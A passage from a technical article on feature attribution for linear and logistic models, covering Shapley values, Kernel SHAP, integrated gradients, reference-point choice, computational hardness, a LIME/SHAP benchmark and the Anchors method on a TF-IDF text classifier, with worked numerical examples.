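where d is the number of features. If the features join one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before j.

For a linear score the sum collapses. Let μ_i be the mean of feature i under the reference distribution. Then

v(S) = b + Σ_{i in S} w_i x_i + Σ_{i not in S} w_i μ_i.

When feature j joins, w_j x_j replaces w_j μ_j and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is w_j (x_j − μ_j) for every coalition, and since the probabilities sum to 1,

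φ_j = w_j (x_j − μ_j).

If v(S) is the score with the features outside S set to their averages, the Shapley values of a linear score equal its integrated gradients with the average input as the reference point. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the expected output given the values of the features in S. The two definitions agree if the features are independent, but if they are dependent, the Shapley values can differ even for a linear score.

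Suppose each of the five features in the example is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then every mean is 1/2, and the Shapley values are (2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1, −0.5). They sum to 4, which is the score of 1 minus the expected score of −3. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models uses the intercept b as the starting value, but completeness requires the expected score. Adding the attributions to b = −5 would give a score of −1, which corresponds to the wrong class.

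These Shapley values are half the contribution scores, and therefore half of LIME's coefficients. The factor of two arises because LIME compares a feature's original value with its flipped value, while SHAP compares it with a random draw, which equals the original value half the time.

### Why sampling error vanishes

A model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions, so SHAP software usually samples them. Sampling need not reduce accuracy on a linear score, because one ordering of the features is enough. In the five-feature example, setting features 1 to 5 to their input values in turn moves the expected score from −3 to −0.5, −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, and these five changes are the Shapley values. Each feature's change is the same in the other 119 orderings. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, notes that averaging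 over a few orderings works well for small or nearly linear models, but that a regression is much more accurate for decision trees.

That regression became Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it fits a linear function of on/off indicators to the model's outputs. Unlike LIME, it does not sort numerical features into bins, and it gives a coalition of s features the weight (d − 1)/(C(d, s) · s · (d − s)), where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With five features, the weight is 0.2 for coalitions of one or four features and 0.067 for two or three. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match the model's outputs for those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression over all coalitions returns the Shapley values.

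For a linear score, v(S) is a linear function of the indicators, with the Shapley values as coefficients, so the regression fits without error and the weights don't affect the result. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, note that Kernel SHAP is exact in this case once the sampled coalitions determine the coefficients. In the five-feature example, the attributions must add up to 4, which leaves four unknowns, so four suitable coalitions are enough.

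Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, bound the error of Shapley value estimates for scores that need not be linear. Their variant of Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP, samples every coalition size equally often. With high probability, its squared error is at most εγ times the squared length of the vector of Shapley values. The factor ε shrinks as the number of samples grows, and γ measures how badly a linear function of the indicators fits v. For a linear score, γ and the error are both 0. On tree models, where γ is positive, they found that the errors of all regression-based estimators grew with γ. With ten evaluations per feature on a dataset about communities, the median relative squared error was 0.016 for the optimised Kernel SHAP and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP.

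Some Shapley value estimators do not benefit from linearity. Witter and colleagues describe one that reuses each sampled coalition for all features, and its variance depends on the size of v(S) itself. If a single feature lifts the score from −3 to 1, and the estimator samples the empty and the full coalition with equal probability, each draw gives an estimate of either 6 or 2. Only the average over many draws approaches the true value of 4.

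Kernel SHAP, too, has a remaining source of error, because users rarely know the means μ_j and estimate them from a background sample. With 100 rows of coin flips, feature 1's attribution of 2.5 has a standard error of 5 × 0.5/√100 = 0.25. If the software uses the same rows for every coalition, the attributions are exact for that sample's mean, so the only error comes from the choice of rows.

### What the axioms settle

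Both integrated gradients and Shapley values owe much of their appeal to axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Four recur throughout the literature. Two of them are completeness and the dummy property, already familiar as formal versions of faithfulness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, with giving meaning to an attribution's size and sign. The other two are:

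- **Linearity** requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives ensembles of voting models as a case where this is useful.
- **Symmetry** requires two features with interchangeable roles in the model, and with equal values in both the input and the reference, to get equal attributions.

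Any method that satisfies completeness, the dummy property and linearity must give feature j of a linear score the attribution w_j (x_j − x′_j), where x′ is the reference point. The score is a constant plus one function w_j x_j for each feature. In the function w_j x_j, every feature except j is a dummy and gets 0, so by completeness feature j gets the whole change. The constant contributes nothing, and linearity lets us add the attributions for these functions. Symmetry follows from the same three properties.

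Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree when the model is not linear. For min(x_1, x_2), with the input (1, 3) and a reference of zeros, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms when features are continuous, and that further axioms are needed to distinguish integrated gradients from Shapley values.

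They also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which omits symmetry as redundant. Their counterexample adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. This method satisfies the theorem's remaining conditions, but for the product of three equal features it gives nearly all the credit to the last one. The error doesn't matter for a linear score, because every order gives the same result.

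For a linear score, the axioms therefore guarantee that the attributions are complete, ignore unused features, and are proportional to the weights, provided that the reference point does not depend on the weights. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and Shapley values computed from a single reference point gave the other seven exactly 0. The attributions are also stable when the input changes. If income rises by one dollar, its attribution changes by the weight per dollar, without the jumps that LIME's bins cause.

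But the guarantee covers only one comparison, and users may have another in mind. In the five-feature example, the score is 1 and feature 4 has a Shapley value of 1. Replacing the feature by its average would lower the score to 0, which still means class 1, but flipping it would lower the score to −1 and change the decision. The axioms also don't guarantee that the values suit other uses. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the values satisfy the axioms but are unsuitable for deciding which features to keep in a model.

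Even the symmetry axiom can seem to fail when the reference is a distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi take the score x + y and an input where both features equal 2. In the reference distribution, the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x is 2 in 90% of cases and y in 10%, the Shapley values are 0.1 for x and 0.9 for y. The model treats the features identically, but y gets more credit because its value in the input is rarer.

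### Who should choose the reference point

All the methods above give the same explanation of a linear score once they share a reference point, but the choice of reference point changes that explanation considerably. The table shows the five-feature input with four references.

| Reference point | Method that uses it | Attributions | Sum | Score at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Gradient times input | (5, 0, 0, 2, −1) | 6 | −5 |
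| Average of coin flips | SHAP | (2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1, −0.5) | 4 | −3 |
| All five features flipped | LIME | (5, −1, 3, 2, −1) | 8 | −7 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | A reference on the decision boundary | (0, −1, 3, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

For yes/no features, changing the reference can shrink an attribution to zero but cannot reverse its sign. This is because each attribution is the contribution score multiplied by the distance between the feature's value and its reference, and that distance lies between 0 and 1. For numerical features, changing the reference can reverse the sign. An income of $50,000 counts in an applicant's favour if the reference is an average of $40,000, and against the applicant if the average is $60,000.

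Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero that also conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. In a loan model, however, an income of zero does carry a signal. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling reference points from the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. On the five-feature model, every yes/no reference on the boundary gives feature 1, the most important feature, an attribution of 0. The other four features can add at most 3 to the weighted sum, short of the threshold of 5, so feature 1 must be on at all of these points. Allowing fractions and taking the nearest boundary point gives attributions of w_j²/40, or (0.625, 0.025, 0.225, 0.1, 0.025). Features 2 and 5 then get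 positive attributions even though they count against the decision. Proportionality fails here because the reference itself depends on the weights.

Experiments have not produced a universal rule for choosing a reference. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compares references for four attribution methods on tabular data and finds that none is best in every case, although some rarely gave useful results. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), changing the reference from an average state to an extreme one changed the attributions for the same neural network. The study concludes that "neither picture is wrong" because the two references correspond to different questions.

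The person asking for an explanation should therefore choose the reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains a prediction for an older man against the general population and then against other older men. In a linear model with a weight of 0.05 per year of age, a 75-year-old man's age would get an attribution of 1.5 against a population averaging 45, and 0.05 against a group averaging 74. The first number would help someone asking why his risk is high, and the second would help a doctor looking for what sets him apart from similar patients. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan rejection against a reference that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant can't change, so that only features the applicant can act on get credit or blame.

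The same technique can conceal discrimination. A lender whose model penalises older applicants could compare each applicant with people of the same age. Age would then get an attribution of 0 in every explanation, and all four axioms would still hold. To detect this, an auditor needs either the model's weights or a reference that the lender did not choose.

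## Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds

Log-odds make proofs easy, but most people who use a logistic regression look at the probability. A bank that forecasts how many of its loans will default adds up probabilities, and an applicant can more easily understand "your income raised your chance of approval by 12 percentage points" than an increase of 0.6 in the log-odds. The probability is σ(w·x + b), which is not a sum of one term per feature. Integrated gradients keep almost all of their properties when applied to the probability instead of the log-odds, but Shapley values do not.

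### Integrated gradients and a single factor

Write z for the score at the input and z′ for the score at the reference point. The partial derivative of the probability for feature j is w_j times the slope of the logistic function at the current score. On the straight line from the reference to the input, the score moves from z′ to z at a constant rate, so the average slope is the change in probability divided by the change in score. Therefore

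IG_j = w_j (x_j − x′_j) · (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′).

The first part is the log-odds attribution. The fraction is positive and the same for every feature, so multiplying by it preserves the signs, ranking and proportions of the attributions. In the five-feature example with all zeros as the reference, the score rises from −5 to 1 and the probability from 0.007 to 0.731. The fraction is therefore 0.724/6, or about 0.121, and the attributions (5, 0, 0, 2, −1) become (0.604, 0, 0, 0.241, −0.121).

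However, the factor differs from one input to the next. It is 0.23 for an applicant whose score rises from 0 to 1, but 0.05 for one whose score rises from 0 to 10, because the probability is already close to 1 after the first few points. A feature that adds one point of log-odds for both applicants therefore gets an attribution of 0.23 in one explanation and 0.05 in the other.

Several methods give the same attributions for the linear score but different ones for the probability. The table shows their results for the five-feature input, with all zeros as the reference. Every method gives features 2 and 3 an attribution of 0.

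| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.983 | 0.393 | −0.197 | 1.180 |
| Occlusion | 0.713 | 0.462 | −0.150 | 1.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.604 | 0.241 | −0.121 | 0.724 |
| Shapley values | 0.585 | 0.234 | −0.095 | 0.724 |

Only the integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, because they sum to the 0.724 change in probability. Gradient times input sums to more than 1, which is impossible for a change in probability. The Shapley values are close to the integrated gradients in this example, but they are not a constant multiple of the log-odds contributions, since features 1 and 4 get about 0.117 per point of log-odds and feature 5 gets 0.095.

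### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

On the probability scale, what a feature adds depends on which other features are already included, so the Shapley formula no longer simplifies as it does for the linear score. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing exact Shapley values for the probability of a logistic regression is #P-hard, even if the features are independent and each takes the values 0 and 1 with equal chance. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula, and researchers believe no fast exact method exists for that.

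Their proof first shows that, with independent features, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected prediction. One direction follows from completeness, because subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the expected prediction.

In the other direction, a program for expected predictions can be used to compute Shapley values. The Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size, so it is enough to know v_k, the total worth of all coalitions with k members. Suppose each feature independently takes its value from the input with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise takes a random value as before. The features are still independent, so the program can handle them. With n features, the expected prediction times (1 + z)^n equals v_0 + v_1 z + … + v_n z^n. Running the program for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations,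 which determine every v_k. *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (2024) extends this direction to related scores such as the Banzhaf value, which gives all coalitions equal weight.

This explains why linear regression and decision trees are easy. The expected prediction of a linear regression is its prediction at the feature means. The expected prediction of a decision tree is the sum of its leaves' outputs, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. When features are independent, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and random forests.

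It remains to show that the expected prediction of a logistic regression is hard to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that a fast program for it could count the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, a #P-hard problem. The construction goes as follows:

1. Let the numbers k_1, …, k_n add up to 2c. Create one yes/no feature per number, so that each input picks out a subset of the numbers.
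2. Give feature i the weight m·k_i and set the intercept to −mc − m/2, where m is large. The score is then m times the amount by which the subset's sum exceeds c, minus m/2.
3. If the sum is greater than c, the score is at least m/2 and the probability is close to 1. Otherwise the score is at most −m/2 and the probability is close to 0.
4. Pair each subset with the numbers it leaves out. If the two sums differ, exactly one of them exceeds c, and the pair contributes about 1 to the total probability. If they are equal, the pair contributes about 0.

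If P of the 2^n subsets give an equal split, the expected prediction is therefore about (2^n − P)/2^(n+1). For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with m = 10, the weights are 10, 20 and 30 and the intercept is −35. Two of the eight subsets, {3} and {1, 2}, give an equal split, so the formula gives 6/16 = 0.375. The model's average prediction is 0.376, which is close enough to identify P = 2.

Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even against a single reference point. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no polynomial-time method can do this for neural networks with sigmoid units, unless the complexity classes P and coNP coincide. The network in the proof has just one unit, so it is a logistic regression. It imitates a vote in which each voter has some number of votes and a motion needs a quota to pass. With votes of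 3, 3 and 1 and a quota of 5, the third voter never changes the outcome, and deciding whether a given voter is in that position is a known coNP-complete problem. If the regression's weights are large enough, the voter's Shapley value exceeds a small threshold exactly when the voter can sometimes change the outcome.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for the class label, a third output that one might explain, as they are for the probability. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up one function per feature. When each feature has a fixed, short list of possible values, computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time for the sum but is #P-complete for the label. Of the kinds of explanation the paper examines, only Shapley values are harder to compute for the label than for the sum.

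The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. Bassan and colleagues show that explaining the label becomes tractable when the weights are coarse, and the same approach works for the probability. For example, a credit scorecard with 30 yes/no features and whole-number weights between −100 and 100 has over a billion possible inputs, but its score can take at most 3,001 values. A program can build a table of how often each score occurs for each coalition size, adding one feature at a time, and compute the Shapley values from its roughly 90,000 entries.

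### What sampling guarantees

The hardness results concern exact values. The reduction requires the expected prediction to about nine decimal places to count the equal splits of 30 numbers, and no explanation needs that much precision.

A simple estimator draws a random reference row and a random order of the features, switches the features to their input values in that order, and records the change in probability at each step. The average change for feature j approaches its Shapley value. For a yes/no feature, the changes all lie between 0 and 1 or all between −1 and 0, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, about 18,500 draws keep the error for one feature to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Covering 30 features at once takes about 35,500 draws, or 1.1 million evaluations of the model, which a laptop can do in seconds for a logistic regression.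 But an error of 0.01 is large next to an attribution of 0.005. Musco and Witter point out that guaranteeing a small error relative to each Shapley value is NP-hard in general.

Kernel SHAP is exact on a linear score but not on a probability, because a linear function of the on/off indicators cannot fit the probability perfectly. The theory of its errors has advanced quickly:

- Musco and Witter proved in 2024 that Leverage SHAP needs on the order of n log n model evaluations for n features to bring the regression's squared error close to the best possible. They report that Chen and colleagues later proved a guarantee for finite samples for Kernel SHAP too.
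- *Shapley Values* (2025) establishes that the estimates of sampled Kernel SHAP become normally distributed as the sample grows, and checks this on a game with four players, where the exact values are easy to compute. Users can base approximate confidence intervals on this result.
- *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error into a leading term and a remainder. If the outputs are bounded, as probabilities are, and the leading term has its usual size, samples on the order of n log⁴ n for Kernel SHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP make the remainder negligible.

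These results apply to any bounded model, so they do not depend on the logistic function. They leave out constants, which makes it hard to calculate from them how many samples a particular dataset needs.

### When the ranking survives

With a single reference point, the order of the features needs no sampling at all. Let c_j = w_j (x_j − x′_j) be the log-odds attribution of feature j, and suppose that c_i is greater than c_j. Swapping i and j in every order in which the features can join gives

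φ_i − φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ),

where S runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. The coalitions S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} differ only in that one has c_i in its score where the other has c_j. The first therefore has the higher score, and since σ is increasing, the higher probability. Every term is positive, so φ_i is greater than φ_j. A similar argument shows that the signs agree. Marzouk and colleagues' theorem makes the exact numbers hard to compute in this setting, yet anyone can read their order from the weights.

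The guarantee covers the order from most positive to most negative. SHAP plots usually order features by absolute size, and that order can change when one attribution is positive and the other negative. Suppose the reference has a score of −3 and three features contribute 2, −2.2 and 6 points. On the log-odds scale, the second feature has a slightly larger absolute attribution than the first. On the probability scale, their Shapley values are 0.170 and −0.113, so the first is larger. Integrated gradients avoid this because they multiply all contributions by the same factor, which also preserves the order by absolute size.

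When the reference is a distribution, even two positive attributions can change order between the log-odds and probability scales. Take two independent yes/no features that are 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.9, weights of 2 and 9, an intercept of −4, and the input (1, 1). The log-odds attributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the first feature ranks higher. On the probability scale, the Shapley values are 0.005 and 0.090, so the second feature's attribution is about 17 times as large as the first's.

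| Reference | Chance of drawing it | Log-odds attributions | Probability attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | (2, 0) | (0.006, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.45 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | (0, 9) | (0, 0.880) |
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | (2, 9) | (0.053, 0.928) |
| Average | | (1.0, 0.9) | (0.005, 0.090) |

In every row, the two scales rank the features in the same order, as the exchange argument requires, but they weight the rows differently. The first feature gets most of its log-odds credit against the reference (0, 1), where the probability only rises from 0.993 to 0.999. The second gets its credit in the two rare rows, where it raises the probability from near 0 to near 1. If the user instead takes the average input (0.5, 0.9) as the single reference, the first feature ranks higher on both scales.

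Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same kind of disagreement for a model with two independent, normally distributed features. They derived Shapley values for the model's log-odds, probability and accept-or-reject decision, and showed that the three sets of values can rank the features differently and even give the same feature different signs. The values for the probability also depend on how widely each feature varies.

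Because the probability attributions depend on spread, they can be nonzero even for features at their averages. Suppose that both features are at their averages, that the intercept is 1, and that the features' contributions to the score have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Both log-odds attributions are 0, but by Kumar and Chandran's formulas the probability attributions are about 0.07 and 0.02. The probability curve flattens above 0.5, so a drop in the score from its average lowers the probability more than an equal rise raises it. Learning that a feature is average therefore raises the expected probability. As a result, an income slightly below average can count against an applicant on the log-odds scale and in the applicant's favour on the probability scale.

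The decision's Shapley values also jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. On the log-odds and probability scales, a small change in the input changes the explanation only a little.

The user also cannot recover the average log-odds by averaging probabilities and converting the result back. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that the two values can differ. If the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance, their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. The choice of scale can change which reasons come first when a lender must explain why it refused credit.

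A user who wants to know how the model combines its inputs should therefore explain the log-odds. Someone who cares about expected losses has good reason to explain the probability, but should expect each feature's importance to depend on the other features and on the population.

### LIME and SHAP on forty datasets

The largest test of these methods on linear models, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023), provides evidence on how much the choice of output matters in practice. It used linear regressions trained on 20 tabular datasets, and logistic regressions and Gaussian naive Bayes classifiers trained on another 20. It compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which averages the change in the output when a feature takes its values from other rows of the data. LIME and SHAP each used 5,000 samples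 per explanation.

As in the earlier study of 20 datasets, Rahnama and colleagues treated the models' own additive terms, such as w_j x_j, as the correct explanation. They measured an explanation's accuracy as the Spearman rank correlation between the absolute values of its scores and those of the additive terms, averaged over the test inputs. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers expected an accurate method to score above 0.7, and not below 0.5.

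| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

LIME and SHAP pass on linear regression and fail on the two classifiers. In their conclusion, Rahnama and colleagues suggest as one possible reason that LIME and SHAP explain probabilities with a linear surrogate. But their description of the experiments states that they passed the log-odds function to all three methods. The earlier version by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues did the same, since the correct scores are on the log-odds scale. If the experiments followed that description, the choice of output explains none of the gap, because a logistic regression's log-odds are as linear as the output of a linear regression.

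Feature type explains much more. Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical features. For logistic regression on those six, LIME averages 0.84 and SHAP 0.68. On the other 14, which include categorical features, both average 0.01.

The reference point is a likely cause. Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features, so their means are 0 and w_j x_j equals the Shapley value w_j (x_j − μ_j). They turned each categorical feature into yes/no columns, one per category, and most of these columns are 0 for any given input. The correct score for a column that is 0 is 0 by definition, while SHAP gives it −w_j μ_j. In the five-feature example, SHAP's attributions (2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1, −0.5) are exact for coin-flip features, yet the rank correlation between their absolute values and those of the w_j x_j scores (5, 0, 0, 2, −1) is only 0.5.

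*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a related result for naive Bayes with two classes. Under a suitable reference distribution, the log-odds contributions and the Shapley values differ only by a shift that is the same for every individual. The distance between two people's explanations is therefore the same under both methods. However, the shift can change the order of the features within one person's explanation, which counts as an error under the study's measure.

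The reference point does not explain all the results. On Spambase, a dataset of emails with 58 numerical features, LIME reached 0.86 but SHAP only 0.22. On linear regression, SHAP's accuracy stayed constant as the number of samples grew. This surprised Rahnama and colleagues, but it is expected because Kernel SHAP is exact on linear functions. On the classifiers, accuracy rose up to 5,000 samples and then fell sharply at 7,000 on two datasets, Donor and Loan. Kernel SHAP should not vary in this way on log-odds that are exactly linear, so something else in the experiments probably affected the results.

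The similarity measure also matters. By cosine similarity, LIME and SHAP average only 0.05 and 0.075 even on linear regression. Those figures are hard to take at face value, because SHAP's formula predicts a cosine close to 1 with standardised features. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that people should not trust LIME and SHAP for high-stakes classification. Their data support a narrower warning that the two methods rank features very differently from w_j x_j on datasets with categorical features. Much of that difference may come from comparing explanations that use different reference points.

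## Anchors on a linear text classifier

Unlike LIME and SHAP, Anchors explains only the decision, so it gives the same result whether the model's output is expressed as log-odds or as a probability. For text, its rules have the form "the review contains 'delicious' and 'great'".

Sarpong and Commey discuss Anchors alongside LIME because the two methods perturb the input in similar ways, and they note that Anchors is still a common baseline for attribution methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed Anchors because readers of a linear explanation cannot tell which other inputs a coefficient applies to. If LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient in "this movie is not bad", a reader may expect the same in "this movie is not good". Anchors instead explains a prediction with a rule, which applies only when all of its conditions hold.

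### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors looks for a rule with a precision of at least 0.95 and the largest possible coverage, which is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule. It cannot compute a rule's precision exactly for a black-box model, so it accepts a rule if the precision reaches the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster search, states the same target.

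Ribeiro and colleagues describe perturbing a text by swapping words for similar ones, but the official software by default replaces words with the token "UNK", for "unknown". Lopardo and colleagues prove that its procedure amounts to flipping a fair coin for each word outside the rule and replacing the word on heads. If a rule fixes two words of a ten-word review, this produces one of 2^8 = 256 equally likely copies. Anchors flips a separate coin for each occurrence of a word, whereas text LIME deletes all occurrences together.

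A ten-word review has 1,023 possible rules, and a hundred-word review has about 10^30, so Anchors searches heuristically:

1. It starts from an empty rule and forms candidates by adding one word.
2. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on perturbed copies. An algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which candidates need more copies. It keeps comparing the leading candidates with their closest rivals until it can tell them apart, up to a tolerance of 0.1.
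3. It keeps the ten best candidates and draws more copies for each until the precision is clearly above or below 0.95.
4. It extends these ten by another word and repeats, and returns the valid rule with the highest coverage.

The number of copies needed in step 3 depends on how far the rule's precision is above 0.95. Confirming that a rule with a precision of 1 exceeds 0.95 takes about 59 copies, since 0.95^59 is just below 0.05. For a rule with a precision of 0.96, it takes about 2,700. For text, the default software chooses the shortest rule rather than the one with the highest coverage, because measuring coverage requires a collection of documents and short rules usually apply more widely.

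The statistical guarantee applies to each step of the search separately. With 95% probability, the ten candidates kept at a step are almost as precise as the true best ten. The final rule may still not be the shortest valid one, because the search may never try a pair of words that only works together if each word looks weak alone.

### The exhaustive version

To prove anything about the result, Lopardo and colleagues replace the heuristic search with an exhaustive one. It considers every non-empty set of words in the document and keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95. From these it picks the shortest, breaking ties by highest precision and then at random.

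The exhaustive version needs exact precisions, but a close estimate often gives the same rule. Suppose the selected rule has a precision of at least 0.9875, and every other valid rule of that length has at most 0.9625. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an estimate with an error below 0.0125 for every rule then leads to the same selection, provided that the threshold is raised by the largest error. Without the higher threshold, a shorter rule with an overestimated precision could pass 0.95 and be selected instead.

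Sampling can provide such an estimate for short texts. The restaurant reviews in the paper's experiments average 11 words, and a review of that length has 2,047 possible rules. By the paper's bound, about 36,000 copies per rule keep all the errors below 0.0125 with 95% probability. The Yelp reviews average 133 words, and a review of that length has roughly 10^40 possible rules, too many for any computer to check.

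The exhaustive version with sampled precisions also produces rules close to those of the default software in practice. Lopardo and colleagues compared the two by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two rules share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For a logistic regression, the similarity was 0.90 on restaurant reviews and 0.71 on Yelp reviews.

However, the theorem does not cover near-ties, because a tiny error can change the result when two rules of the same length are almost equally precise.

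### The precision of a rule for a linear classifier

The classifiers in this analysis read a document through TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The TF-IDF value of word j is m_j v_j, where m_j is the number of times the word occurs in the document and

v_j = ln((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1.

N is the number of documents in the collection, and N_j is the number that contain the word. The inverse document frequency v_j is 1 for a word that occurs in every document and 5.6 for a word that occurs in 9 of 999 documents.

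The linear score is b + Σ_j w_j v_j m_j, so each occurrence of word j adds c_j = w_j v_j to it. The token "UNK" does not occur in the collection and has a value of 0, so replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word.

Suppose a rule fixes a_j of the m_j occurrences of word j. Each of the other m_j − a_j occurrences survives with probability 1/2, which gives it an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The score of a random copy therefore has the mean

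μ = b + ½ Σ_j c_j (m_j + a_j)

and the variance

s² = ¼ Σ_j c_j² (m_j − a_j).

The score is a sum of independent random terms. If there are many and none dominates, it approximately follows a normal distribution, and the precision, which is the probability of a positive score, is

precision ≈ Φ(μ/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fixing a word with positive points raises the mean and lowers the variance, and if the mean is positive, both changes raise the precision.

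### A worked review

A classifier trained on 999 reviews has an intercept of −1.5. It assigns nonzero weights to five of the ten words in the invented review "Delicious food, great prices, friendly staff, but slow and noisy".

| Word | Weight w_j | Reviews containing it | v_j | Points c_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 1.0 | 19 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| great | 1.2 | 99 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| friendly | 0.3 | 49 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
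| slow | −0.7 | 24 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| noisy | −0.3 | 9 | 5.6 | −1.7 |

The points sum to 5.1, so the score is 3.6 and the review counts as positive. With only five relevant words, we can count the copies and check the approximation.

| Words fixed | Exact precision | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.594 | 0.611 |
| slow | 0.438 | 0.429 |
| friendly | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| great | 0.813 | 0.835 |
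| delicious | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| delicious, friendly | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| great, friendly | 0.875 | 0.882 |
| delicious, great | 1 | 0.998 |

No single word reaches a precision of 0.95. With "delicious" and "great" both fixed, the lowest possible score is 8.9 − 5.0 − 1.5 = 2.4, so every copy is classified as positive. No other two-word rule is valid. "Great" has the larger weight, but "delicious" is rarer and adds more to the score.

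### How tight the error bound is

Lopardo and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the normal approximation for rules that fix at most half of the document, if no word has a weight of 0. For d distinct words, the error is at most

7.15 · (largest |c_j| / smallest |c_j|)³ · (largest m_j / smallest m_j)^(3/2) / √d.

If both ratios are 1, the bound is 7.15/√d, which falls below 0.05 only when the document has more than about 20,000 distinct words. If the largest |c_j| is twice the smallest, the document must have 64 times as many, or about 1.3 million. For the five relevant words of the invented review, the bound is about 218, while the largest error in the table is 0.06.

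Rounding up in the proof makes its error bound much looser. The Berry–Esseen theorem, on which the proof relies, limits the error to 0.56/√n when n words are left to chance, each occurs once, and all have equal points. Even this tighter bound falls below 0.05 only from about 125 words, more than most reviews contain, and unequal points make it larger.

The evidence that the approximation works for realistic documents is therefore numerical. Lopardo and colleagues simulated 100,000 copies for several document and rule sizes, with points drawn from a normal distribution and word counts between 1 and 10. The approximation fitted well even for documents with few distinct words, but could be inaccurate for rules that fixed more than half of the document.

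These formulas use plain TF-IDF values, but the common library scikit-learn rescales each document's vector to length 1 by default. If the intercept is 0, the rescaling makes no difference, because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. For other intercepts, Lopardo and colleagues prove a similar approximation and conjecture that the words enter the rule in the same order.

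### Which words enter the rule

The main theorem describes the rule that the exhaustive search selects when it uses the normal approximation in place of the exact precision. It makes three assumptions:

- No two words have equal points.
- At least one word has a positive weight.
- The intercept is greater than minus half the document's score. On average, copies with no words fixed then keep more than a quarter of the original score.

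By the theorem, the rule contains only words with positive weights. All occurrences of the word with the most points enter first, then those of the next word, until the precision reaches 0.95. In the invented review, the intercept of −1.5 is above the limit of −1.8, and the rule consists of the top two words. The same result holds with the signs reversed for a document that the model classifies as negative.

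A simpler argument gives the same order for the exact precision, without assuming a long document or a condition on the intercept. Deleting a word with negative points always raises the score, so fixing such a word can only lower the precision.

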